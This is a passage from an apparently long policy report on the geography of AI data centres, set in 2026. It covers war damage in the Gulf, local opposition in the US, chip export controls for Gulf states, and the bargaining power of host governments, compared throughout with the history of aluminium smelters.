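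The worst damage at Al Taweelah came from the loss of electricity. The production lines shut down without control and metal solidified inside them, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Top Gulf Aluminum Producer EGA Halted Output After Iran Strike*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). The company then had to clean out and restart 1,262 cells one at a time. It restarted the first on 26 May and had 89 working by 2 July (*EGA reports strong early progress in Al Taweelah restart*, Aletihad, 2026). By late August it had 315 working. Restoration reached 75 per cent on 1 December, and the company expected full output in the first quarter of 2027 (Jain, *EGA restarts first Al Taweelah potline as smelter restoration reaches 75%*, 2026).

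Al Taweelah normally makes about 1.5 million tonnes a year. If the restarts proceeded steadily between those dates, the smelter had lost roughly 780,000 tonnes of production by 1 December, more than all four American smelters made in 2024. At $3,150 a tonne, that metal would have sold for about $2.5 billion. The repairs will cost about $400 million, according to *EGA’s Al Taweelah smelter restoration works reach 25% after Iran strike damage* (Rahman, 2026). A new smelter of the same size would cost at least $12 billion by the Aluminum Association's estimate, so most of the original investment survived.

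Emirates Global Aluminium's other smelter, at Jebel Ali, kept running at full capacity, but finished metal piled up there until the company found routes through ports outside the strait. A data centre sends its output through cables, so it would not have this problem unless an attacker also cut the cables.

### The attacks on data centres

Iran hit data centres four weeks before it hit the smelters. On 1 March drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*, Associated Press). The company advised customers to move their work to other regions.

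Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other, so that if one fails the others can take over. This protects customers against a fire or a local power cut. But the drones knocked out two of the three Emirati zones for more than 24 hours, disrupting banks, payment companies and ride-hailing services across the Gulf, according to The Next Web (2026).

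Six months later, Amazon could not restore its Bahrain region or recover data held only in one of the Emirati zones, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). In early April, Iran said it had also hit an Oracle site in Dubai, but DataCentreNews UK reports that local authorities denied this.

These were cloud data centres that served ordinary businesses. An attack on a training cluster would inconvenience fewer people straight away, and the developer could resume from a saved copy of the model if it had chips elsewhere. But the owner would lose more money. Chips are the most expensive part of a cluster, water or fire can ruin them, and in 2026 replacements were scarce. Ordinary property insurance also tends to exclude war damage.

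### Did Gulf AI investment slow down?

The largest Gulf project has changed, but the companies involved deny that they are leaving. In *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, Combs (2026) reports a claim at a June forum that major technology companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region. In *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, Combs (2026) reports that Ruth Berry of Nvidia said in October that the region's AI plans had not changed. Nvidia has little reason to say otherwise, because it sells the chips for these projects.

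Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Emirates was quietly revising its plan for a 5,000-megawatt campus in Abu Dhabi because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Iran had threatened the site in April. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that several smaller, hardened sites would replace the single campus.

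The Emirates could spend as much on several sites as on one, so total investment need not fall, and the United States has eased its chip controls for the country since the war. But the new plan gives up the enormous power supply at a single site that would have made the campus exceptional for training. Smaller sites are better suited to inference, unless developers learn to split their largest training runs across them. Dispersal forces an attacker to hit more targets, but it gives limited protection in a small country, as Amazon's separate Emirati zones showed.

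### How Americans voted on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the votes. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than half were in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

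Some results went further than a new planning rule. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1,400 megawatts, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

A town seldom holds such a vote unless opposition is already strong, so the 40 losses overstate opposition in the average town. But in an NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the losses to anger over utility bills and pollution.

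Data centres also lack the local supporters that smelters had. When Rio Tinto threatened to close Tiwai Point, about 1,000 workers and their neighbours had a reason to want cheap power for the company. TeraWulf expects to employ 95 people at its Hawesville data centre. Jobs don't guarantee local support, though. Inola's town council suspended permits for a planned smelter despite the promise of more than 1,000 jobs.

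### Limits in New York and Texas

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the industry's largest kind, in July 2026. A longer halt in Texas would matter more, because the state is due to get about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

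Texas has already tried a short pause on new data centres. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that Governor Abbott, who had once courted the industry, turned against it during his re-election campaign. In August he paused approvals to power up new large data centres and asked for an audit of every one seeking a grid connection. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them. The regulator's automated system still issued some construction permits, and the regulator had to suspend 17 of them.

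Abbott lost the election, and by 16 November the regulator was issuing permits again. The freeze had lasted eight weeks, and a builder might wait longer than that for a transformer. By then the grid operator had collected answers from 93 per cent of the sites but had not published its findings. One of the first approvals was for a gas-fired power plant of about 750 megawatts to serve a SpaceX data centre.

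The winner, Gina Hinojosa, wants a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on 19 January 2027, and laws passed that spring would generally take effect on 1 September, so a moratorium lasting until then would run for more than seven months. It might spare large sites already under construction, but Abbott's August order showed that a state can also delay a finished data centre by refusing to let it switch on.

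Texas may also make data centres more expensive. Hinojosa wants developers to use union labour and to prove that households won't pay more for power or water. Twenty-three of the 31 state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, support a bill to repeal the industry's sales-tax exemption. The exemption's projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

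### What President Trump threatened

On 20 November Trump told reporters that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres in other countries, then softened this to "they can, but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them" (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*). He argued that China would otherwise take all the data centres.

Trump gave no rate, date or method of enforcement, and said he had not yet told his officials about the plan. Congress, which the Democrats had just won, would normally have to approve a new tax. It is also unclear who would pay. At the Abu Dhabi campus, an Emirati company, G42, holds the land and construction interests while OpenAI would use the computers, so a tax on American builders might not apply to the project at all.

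Six days later, Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggested that uncertainty over American policy might give Gulf technology companies an edge. They could build what American companies were afraid to, but would still need American chips.

Trump also urged American towns to accept data centres and charge for them: "Make them pay you, make them pay your community, but don't shut them off." *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that companies were already offering to take fewer subsidies and give communities more money. The day before Trump spoke, the Senate had passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and to make data centres pay for the energy and grid upgrades they need. If the House agrees, developers will probably pay more but wait less, and most of them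 should welcome that trade.

### Destruction, delay and a higher price

War can destroy a site, while local opposition usually delays it or makes it more expensive. The Carnegie model allows a rough comparison of destruction, delay and added expense. Replacing everything at a site like Abilene would cost $32 billion, or about $2.7 billion per 100 megawatts. Losing 18 months as well would raise the total to roughly $3.5 billion per 100 megawatts. The last column shows how likely such a loss would have to be for its expected cost to equal that of each of the other setbacks.

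| Setback | Cost per 100 megawatts | Equivalent chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Attack destroys the site | $3,540 million | 100% |
| One-year delay | $543 million | 15% |
| State withdraws typical tax incentives | $338 million | 10% |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | 5% |

On these figures, a developer facing a year's delay at home could reasonably choose a foreign site with a one-in-ten chance of destruction, if it could open there on time. Few lenders would agree, because they could lose the whole loan and would gain little from an earlier opening. The calculation leaves out the danger to staff, but an attack might do only partial damage, as at Al Taweelah.

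### Another county or another country?

American developers rarely have to choose between a year's delay and building in a war zone, because they can look for another American site first. The votes of 3 November bound only individual towns and counties, and even statewide limits would leave plenty of room to build. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity, so more than half is in other states.

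Singapore's limits on data centres pushed construction abroad, but only across the strait to Johor. A company blocked in Ohio or Texas can make the equivalent move to a neighbouring county or state, where it can keep its lenders and contractors and needs no export licence.

A data-centre company has agreed to buy a site in New York despite the state's moratorium. *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg, reports that in October 2026, three months after New York imposed the moratorium, Alcoa agreed to sell part of its closed Massena East smelter to the company for up to $315 million. The site's existing equipment can supply up to 435 megawatts. The buyer presumably expects the moratorium to end or not to apply.

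Local opposition would push more clusters abroad if several large states stopped construction at the same time and for years. Even then, inference sites would probably leave first, because they can be smaller and are easier to spread among countries. Companies building the largest clusters would need another place with more than a thousand megawatts to spare, and few countries can offer that quickly.

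## What power do chip export controls give the United States over location?

A country with a thousand megawatts of spare power may still need American permission to fill a data centre with chips. Countries that hosted aluminium smelters faced no such control over their raw materials. Iceland needed a customer and a lender before it could build the Búrfell dam, but no foreign government could stop a ship from bringing alumina to the smelter at Straumsvík.

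The closest parallel to chip export controls is Ghana, where Kaiser, with the American government's backing, controlled the alumina supply for its smelter. A smelter needs alumina constantly, so a supplier can soon shut it down by stopping deliveries. Chips, however, work for years after they are delivered. The United States can keep a new cluster from opening by withholding chips, but it has less control over one that is already running.

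### How chip licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which exports need a licence. Whether an AI chip needs one depends on how powerful it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, and where the user's parent company has its headquarters. The rules also cover chips made abroad that have a specified connection to the United States, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). A shipment from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi, or a later resale, can therefore need an American licence.

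The bureau has changed these rules often. In November 2023 it began requiring a licence for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, even if the data centre was elsewhere. In 2024 it offered to approve some foreign data centres in advance, so that suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government first had to promise that the technology would be "safe and secure".

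The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, days before it left office. Its AI diffusion rule required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for some. It also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, which are the numbers that training produces and the developer keeps private. The weight controls covered models trained with at least 100 trillion trillion operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

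Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. But it did not formally repeal the rule, and the worldwide requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security was enforcing that requirement only for certain countries and for companies controlled from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Some exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it did.

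On 16 November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules again, this time without public consultation. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will send chips on to other countries. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence.

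US chip licensing rules for Malaysian buyers, including developers in Johor, changed three times in 22 months, about the time it takes to build a large data centre. These buyers generally needed no licence at the end of 2024, faced a licence requirement under the diffusion rule, no longer faced it when the Trump administration dropped that rule, and need a licence now.

| Buyer of advanced AI chips | Permission needed in December 2026 |
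|---|---|
| Company building in the United States | None |
| British or Japanese company building at home | Usually none |
| Emirati government, or one of eight American companies in the Emirates | None |
| G42, the Emirates' main AI company | None until 6 April 2027 |
| Buyer in Qatar | Authorisation, up to an agreed total |
| Buyer in Malaysia | Licence |
| Chinese-owned company | Licence, wherever it builds |

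### The Emirates rule

The United Arab Emirates gained an exemption when Malaysia lost its own. The United States and the Emirates had agreed in May 2025 to cooperate on AI, but Emirati buyers still needed licences. The first licences came that autumn, after the Emirates had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed the Emirati company G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and by July 2026 it had received only a first batch.

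The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July. It lets these organisations receive advanced chips in the Emirates without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies in general.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
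- G42 and its cloud business, Core42, until 6 April 2027. To keep the exemption after that, they must become American companies or win a new approval.

Anthropic is not on the list. Any company can ask to join it, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, still needs licences, but the bureau promises to treat its applications favourably.

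The rule's main justifications for this treatment are the military partnership between the two countries and the Emirates' help in the war against Iran. It also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the Emirates' own export controls, which an American officer stationed there helps monitor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the Emirates reaffirmed its promise to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

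Officially, the rule would save about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. Experts thought access to chips alone could be worth billions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner against Iran does not prove a country can keep a data centre secure. According to The Circuit's *U.S. expands UAE access to chips, satellites, military technology*, the Emirates is the only member of its new export category outside the main international export-control agreements.

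Democrats in Congress also objected to the rule, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, had bought a large stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the rule smelled like "an illegal pay-to-play scheme", and Senator Elizabeth Warren called it corrupt. The White House denies any conflict of interest. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that the rule contains no evidence that these dealings influenced it.

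### The Qatar agreement

Qatar got a limited allowance instead of an exemption. Under an agreement of 23 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund set up QAI in December 2025 and owns it, according to Middle East Eye's *Qatar joins US Pax Silica*.

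A limit on chips also limits the size of a cluster. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, published by Just Security (2026), estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. The table applies that ratio to the other figures.

| | Chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Approved for G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 100 MW |
| QAI, through 2028 | 100,000 | 290 MW |
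| American operators in Qatar, through 2028 | 200,000 | 570 MW |
| Needed to fill the 5,000-megawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi | 1,750,000 | 5,000 MW |

The chips approved for G42 in 2025 would have filled only 2 per cent of the Abu Dhabi campus. If Qatar installed its whole allowance of chips at one site, the cluster would draw about 860 megawatts, less than the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can already draw. These comparisons are rough because the agreement does not define "advanced chip" and the chips on sale in 2028 will probably be more powerful.

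Under the conditions outlined in the announcement, operators must control who enters the buildings and who uses the chips remotely, and must check their customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance, but the announcement does not say how often inspections will take place, what Qatar must report or what the penalty for a breach is. It also does not name any of the American operators. It mentions that Qatar agreed in 2025 to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States, but does not link any sum to the chips.

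Even the ownership of the data centres is unclear. The department says American companies will operate them, while Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), a Dow Jones report, says American companies will own them. An American company could run a Qatari-owned building, and the two countries might disagree about who could keep the chips in a dispute. Icelanders knew far more about the Alusuisse agreement because their parliament printed it.

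### What remains after delivery

American leverage is greatest when a host has spent money on a data centre but has no chips to put in it. The Emirates had to produce detailed investment plans before getting licences. Judging by the Carnegie model, a Gulf owner with a finished 100-megawatt building and no licence could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in six months. This reverses Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because the host can sink its own money before the United States has committed anything.

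Revoking a licence stops future shipments but doesn't switch off chips already delivered. The bureau can still make those chips harder to use. Its guidance of May 2026 told legitimate data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they had. The wording suggests that officials believe they could order operators to stop. An American operator would almost certainly obey, but a foreign one might not if its own government told it to carry on.

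A cluster also needs replacement parts. Many are controlled goods, so an owner that loses its permission may have to take working chips from one rack to repair another. It could do this for some time, but the cluster would gradually shrink.

The need for new chips probably gives the United States a stronger hold. The computing needed for the leading model has recently grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a cluster that could meet this need when it opened would have a fifth of the required computing after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. A host that wants to keep frontier training therefore needs American permission again every year or two, but one that mainly wants inference can go longer without it by using old chips.

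The American government can also keep some control by choosing who runs the cluster. Its authority over an American company continues after the chips arrive. This may be why two-thirds of Qatar's allowance is for American operators and why G42 has to become American to be sure of keeping its exemption. The rule does not specify what would make G42 an American company, but people familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that American investors would own most of it.

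The exemption could also end early. The Commerce Department issued the Emirates rule without consultation, so a later administration could reverse it just as quickly. That threat would matter most to a company still planning to expand.

### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese developer can use chips without importing them by renting a cluster in another country, training a model there over the internet and copying it home. Export controls handle this poorly because nobody ships chips to China.

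The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* tried to solve the problem by controlling model weights. It warned cloud companies that training a powerful model for a customer from most foreign countries created "a substantial risk" of an illegal export, since the customer could send the weights anywhere. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule, it replaced this control with a narrower policy. A supplier might need a licence if it knew, or had reason to know, that a model trained for a Chinese company would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but it could still legally rent out chips to train an ordinary chatbot.

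The rule of November 2026 is meant to make such training harder for companies from "countries of concern", and it requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Johnson's account leaves the rule's exact reach unclear. It says the new restrictions apply to data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, but the passage quoted from the rule refers to companies headquartered in those countries. A rule based on a company's headquarters would cover a Chinese developer renting in Malaysia or the Emirates, and would close a much larger gap.

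The gap in controls on Chinese remote access had just widened in the Emirates. Just Security points out that the limits there were conditions of individual export licences, so they lapsed for buyers that no longer needed a licence. Whether the November rule restores them depends on which reading of the rule is right.

Checking customers is difficult because a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* explains that the bureau can punish foreign companies that help by adding them to the Entity List, even if they have broken no export rule. Being listed restricts their access to American goods, which is a serious threat to a data-centre company that needs more Nvidia chips but a weaker one to a shell company set up for a single contract.

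### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Some Chinese buyers get the physical chips through smugglers. American policymakers are looking into Megaspeed, a Chinese company linked to $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports that some of those chips may have gone to China.

Smuggling weakens the controls, but it has not given China as much computing power as the United States. By Epoch AI's median estimate, all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 together have less than half the computing power of Colossus 2, and they probably went to many different buyers. A developer that wants a record-size cluster needs hundreds of thousands of similar chips at about the same time, which is much harder for smugglers to supply.

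A host that the United States refuses to supply with chips could turn to Huawei, as aluminium companies turned to another country when one asked too much for its electricity. For now Huawei has few chips to sell, and even its own site at Horinger has a fraction of the computing power of the biggest American clusters. A Gulf government could use Huawei chips for a modest inference site, but could not credibly threaten to fill a thousand-megawatt campus with them. If Huawei's output grows, that threat will give hosts more bargaining power.

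### China's draft controls

Countries that choose Chinese technology may soon need Beijing's permission. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. The draft also covers methods for designing AI chips with side-by-side or stacked parts.

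According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when a foreign customer uses it through an API. A Chinese developer could therefore serve Malaysian users from Inner Mongolia without a licence, but might need one to install the same model in Johor. If China adopts the draft, Chinese companies will have a reason to run inference in China, as long as they have enough chips there.

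China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The controls may change before they become final. However, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies already have to register some transfers in advance.

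### Do chip exports extend American reach or give it away?

The Commerce Department argued in 2025 that selling chips to the Gulf would promote American dominance in AI. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sales as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent for how the United States deals with partner countries on AI. On this view, a host that builds with American chips accepts American security rules, depends on American suppliers and has less reason to turn to China. The host may also pay for clusters in the United States. G42's chief executive has promised that the company will match in the United States whatever it builds in the Emirates, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

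A Just Security article, two of whose authors worked on the Carnegie model, replies that the Emirates rule gave away control over computing for very little. The Emirates made no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. G42 can now buy as many chips as it can pay for, without the security conditions on its earlier shipments, and American officials will know less about what happens to the chips. That could make it easier for someone to steal a model's weights. The article also predicts that the Emirates will gain influence over American AI policy.

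The case for exporting chips to Qatar is more convincing than the case for exporting them to the Emirates. Qatar gets a fixed number of chips under security conditions, and it has a reason to keep to those conditions because it will want more chips after 2028. The rule for the Emirates removes the licences that American officials could use to impose such conditions. Turning G42 into an American company might restore some of that authority, but only if American owners actually controlled it.

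Favouring one host country also makes it harder to refuse others. Just Security predicted in the summer that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would ask for what the Emirates had received. By the end of November, Qatar had an allowance more than eight times as large as the one G42 got in 2025, and Nvidia had announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030. Governments competing for smelters once matched each other's hydropower discounts, but those competing for compute can press the United States to match the chip allowances it has given their neighbours.

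Permission to buy chips does not make a site profitable. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months to connect in the Emirates, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security calculates that the Emirates would probably lose its financial advantage if the war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs by 10 per cent and added a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the investment. An American company on the exempt list could then earn more by installing its chips in Texas, even though it could import unlimited chips into Abu Dhabi.

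## What can a host government demand of an AI developer?

A government that hosts an AI cluster has plenty of authority over the building, but much less over the model. Governments that sold electricity to smelters bargained with the company that made the metal, whereas the host of an AI cluster may be bargaining with a property company that has never trained a model. The chips may belong to a cloud company and the model to its customer, who can copy the finished file to another country.

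### What each power reaches

The table shows the main powers a host government has over a cluster on its territory.

| Power | Who or what it reaches | What the government can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | The building and the company that builds it | Limits on noise, pollution and water use |
| Electricity supply | The site's operator and everyone who uses its computers | A partial or complete shutdown |
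| Tax | The owners of the building and equipment | Money |
| Inspection and reporting | The operator | Records of power use, chips and customers |
| Courts | Any company with staff or property in the country | Documents, damages or an order to stop |

Permits are most useful to a government before construction. In New York's moratorium, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the governor told the state's environmental department to pause applications for discretionary data-centre permits. But at that stage the government may not know which AI developer will use the site. Pennsylvania's *Executive Order 2026-05* (Governor's Office, 2026) describes most of the state's proposed data centres as "speculative in nature, with no identified end user". At Hawesville, for example, Anthropic signed its lease more than three months after TeraWulf had agreed terms with the electricity cooperatives.

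Cutting off the electricity would stop any cluster, but utilities usually need a legally recognised reason to do it. The Hawesville cooperatives can cut the supply to protect the grid or if TeraWulf doesn't pay. Those terms don't let them cut it over an objection to an AI model, so Kentucky would probably need a new law to cut the power for that reason.

Taxes raise money but give the government no say over the model. A state can also stop offering tax breaks, as Nebraska did when its governor ended data centres' access to a state incentive programme (Nebraska Governor's Office, *Gov. Pillen Signs Executive Order on Data Centers*).

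Reporting rules mostly cover energy and water. From July 2027, existing data centres in Pennsylvania must report their use of both every year, and state agencies there may no longer sign nondisclosure agreements about data-centre projects, Ballard Spahr explains. These reports will show how large a site is but not what its computers are doing.

A court can order a developer to stop using a model, but the order is hard to enforce if the company has no staff or property in the country. Copies of the model elsewhere would keep working in any case.

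### What Kentucky asked for

Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, set out the state's demands in an executive order on 6 August 2026. *Beshear issues executive order to protect against 'harmful impacts' of data centers* (Niemeyer, 2026) reports that state officials must refuse permits to any data centre that would harm air, water or protected wetlands. The utility regulator must reject rate increases meant to recover a data centre's costs from other customers. Developers must submit an energy plan and promise to pay their full share of taxes. They must also answer residents' questions openly, according to the Kentucky Association of Counties.

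The order leaves local governments to decide whether to welcome a project. More than 30 Kentucky communities had already adopted moratoriums or similar policies, according to WUKY's *If you cannot meet it, you're not coming to Kentucky* (2026).

TeraWulf filed its energy plan for Hawesville eight days later. It told the state that its power agreement, negotiated in March, already met the order's requirements and needed no changes. The state therefore gained no new terms from TeraWulf, at least in August, though the order may have more effect on companies that have not yet signed a contract.

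Much of the plan explains how other electricity customers will benefit. When Big Rivers, the cooperative that supplies the site, earns more than a set margin, it uses 60 per cent of the excess to pay down costs that it would otherwise recover from customers, including losses from the departure of its smelters. It credits the other 40 per cent to customers' bills. The data centre's payments should increase both amounts.

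TeraWulf expects to pay more than $22 million in local taxes in the first full year, most of it property tax. It expects state and local taxes to total more than $1 billion over the 20-year lease, or about $50 million a year. That is less than 2 per cent of the roughly $3.2 billion a year the cluster will cost to run. As evidence of consultation, the company cites a public meeting that about 200 people attended three weeks after it announced its purchase of the site.

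The state's utility regulator approved the power agreement a week after TeraWulf filed the plan. Niemeyer (2026) reports in *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County* that the regulator counted the tax revenue as a benefit but noted that it was "not guaranteed". A lawyer for an environmental group warned that other customers might still have to pay for regional transmission. Gary Elder, who had worked at the smelter for 40 years, told Niemeyer, "We haven't seen the bad yet," though he thought the data centre might turn out well.

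Neither the requirements Niemeyer lists nor TeraWulf's August plan covers the safety of Anthropic's models. Although Kentucky knew by then that Anthropic would be the tenant, it did not ask what the company would train at Hawesville, how it would test the resulting models or whether anyone could inspect the computers. But the officials reviewing the project regulate pollution and electricity prices, and TeraWulf could not have made promises about models it doesn't build.

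Even the demands Kentucky did make may face a legal challenge. Critics questioned whether a governor can tell the utility regulator to reject rate increases, and Beshear replied that the order was "fully enforceable", according to Z93 Country's *Beshear defends executive order on data centers* (2026). The president of the state senate supported the aim but wanted the legislature to write the rules.

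### Does the host gain power once the cluster is running?

Vernon expected a host's bargaining power to grow once a foreign company had sunk its money there. Anthropic will have about $10 billion of computing equipment and a $19 billion lease at Hawesville. The table shows how much of each commitment would remain if the equipment lost its value evenly over five years and Anthropic then replaced it at the same price.

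| Time since opening | Value left in equipment | Rent still to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Opening day | $10 billion | $19.0 billion |
| 3 years | $4 billion | $16.2 billion |
| 5 years, before replacement | $0 | $14.3 billion |
| 5 years, after replacement | $10 billion | $14.3 billion |
| 10 years, before replacement | $0 | $9.5 billion |

Kentucky would have the most bargaining power just after new chips arrived and the least when Anthropic was deciding whether to buy the next set. The owner of the Bell Bay smelter in Tasmania similarly gained leverage each time the old plant needed a large investment. The developer of an AI cluster could gain that leverage every five years, or sooner if the chips become outdated faster.

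The lease ties Anthropic to the site for longer than the chips do, but how tightly depends on the market for powered buildings. While such buildings are scarce, Anthropic would struggle to find another place for its equipment, which strengthens Kentucky's bargaining position. But scarcity would also make leaving less expensive, because Anthropic could more easily find a new tenant for Hawesville, if its lease allows that. TeraWulf, the landlord, can't leave in the same way because it can't move its buildings, so Vernon's theory fits it better than it fits Anthropic.

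In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs about $2.2 billion for a site of this size. If moving the cluster would cost Anthropic about that much, Kentucky could raise its taxes by up to roughly $440 million a year over the five-year life of the chips before leaving became the cheaper option. That is almost nine times the average annual tax TeraWulf expects the project to generate. But such an increase could drive away later projects, including TeraWulf's larger site in the east of the state.

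Kentucky's utility regulator has kept more authority than Ghana had over its smelter. Ghana could not change the smelter's power price without the World Bank's consent. Under the agreement TeraWulf filed, the electricity service at Hawesville remains subject to the regulator's rules "as may be applicable and effective from time to time". A threat to close the data centre would also carry little weight, because so few people will work there.

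An AI developer can move its work without moving its machines. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as hard to relocate, because thousands of chips have to work in step, and inference as somewhat easier. Training is hard to relocate if the developer's spare computers are scattered, but a developer with another large cluster free can move training there, which reduces the host government's leverage over it.

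A foreign host, unlike Kentucky, also risks losing access to the next chips. If it made heavy demands of an American developer, the United States could take the company's side and refuse an export licence.

### A host with 5 per cent and a host with 40 per cent

What a host can demand depends more on its share of a developer's computing than on the size of any one site. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, its revenue is proportional to its computing, and a host shuts down all of the developer's computing on its territory. The developer could replace a small amount within three months by renting elsewhere, but replacing a large amount would take 18 months because someone would have to build new sites.

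| | Host has 5% | Host has 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost in the first month | About $170 million | About $1.3 billion |
| Time to replace the computing | 3 months | 18 months |
| Total loss if replacements arrive steadily | $250 million | $12 billion |

Now suppose the host wants every new model to wait a month for safety tests, which would cost the developer $1 billion. If the host had 5 per cent of the developer's computing, the developer would give up its site there rather than accept the tests. If the host had 40 per cent, the developer would accept them to keep its sites. The second host has eight times the share of computing, but losing its sites would cost the developer 48 times as much because recovery would take much longer.

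These figures are invented, and the result for the smaller host depends heavily on how quickly the developer can find other computers. If a chip shortage lengthened the search from three months to a year, the loss would rise to $1 billion and the developer might agree to the tests. A host with 5 per cent could also ask for something cheaper, such as records of who uses the chips. Keeping these might cost a few million dollars a year, and a developer would probably not give up a site to avoid that.

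Developers can protect themselves by spreading their clusters among several countries, as aluminium companies spread their smelters. The United States is probably the only country that now hosts at least 40 per cent of a leading American developer's computing.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States?

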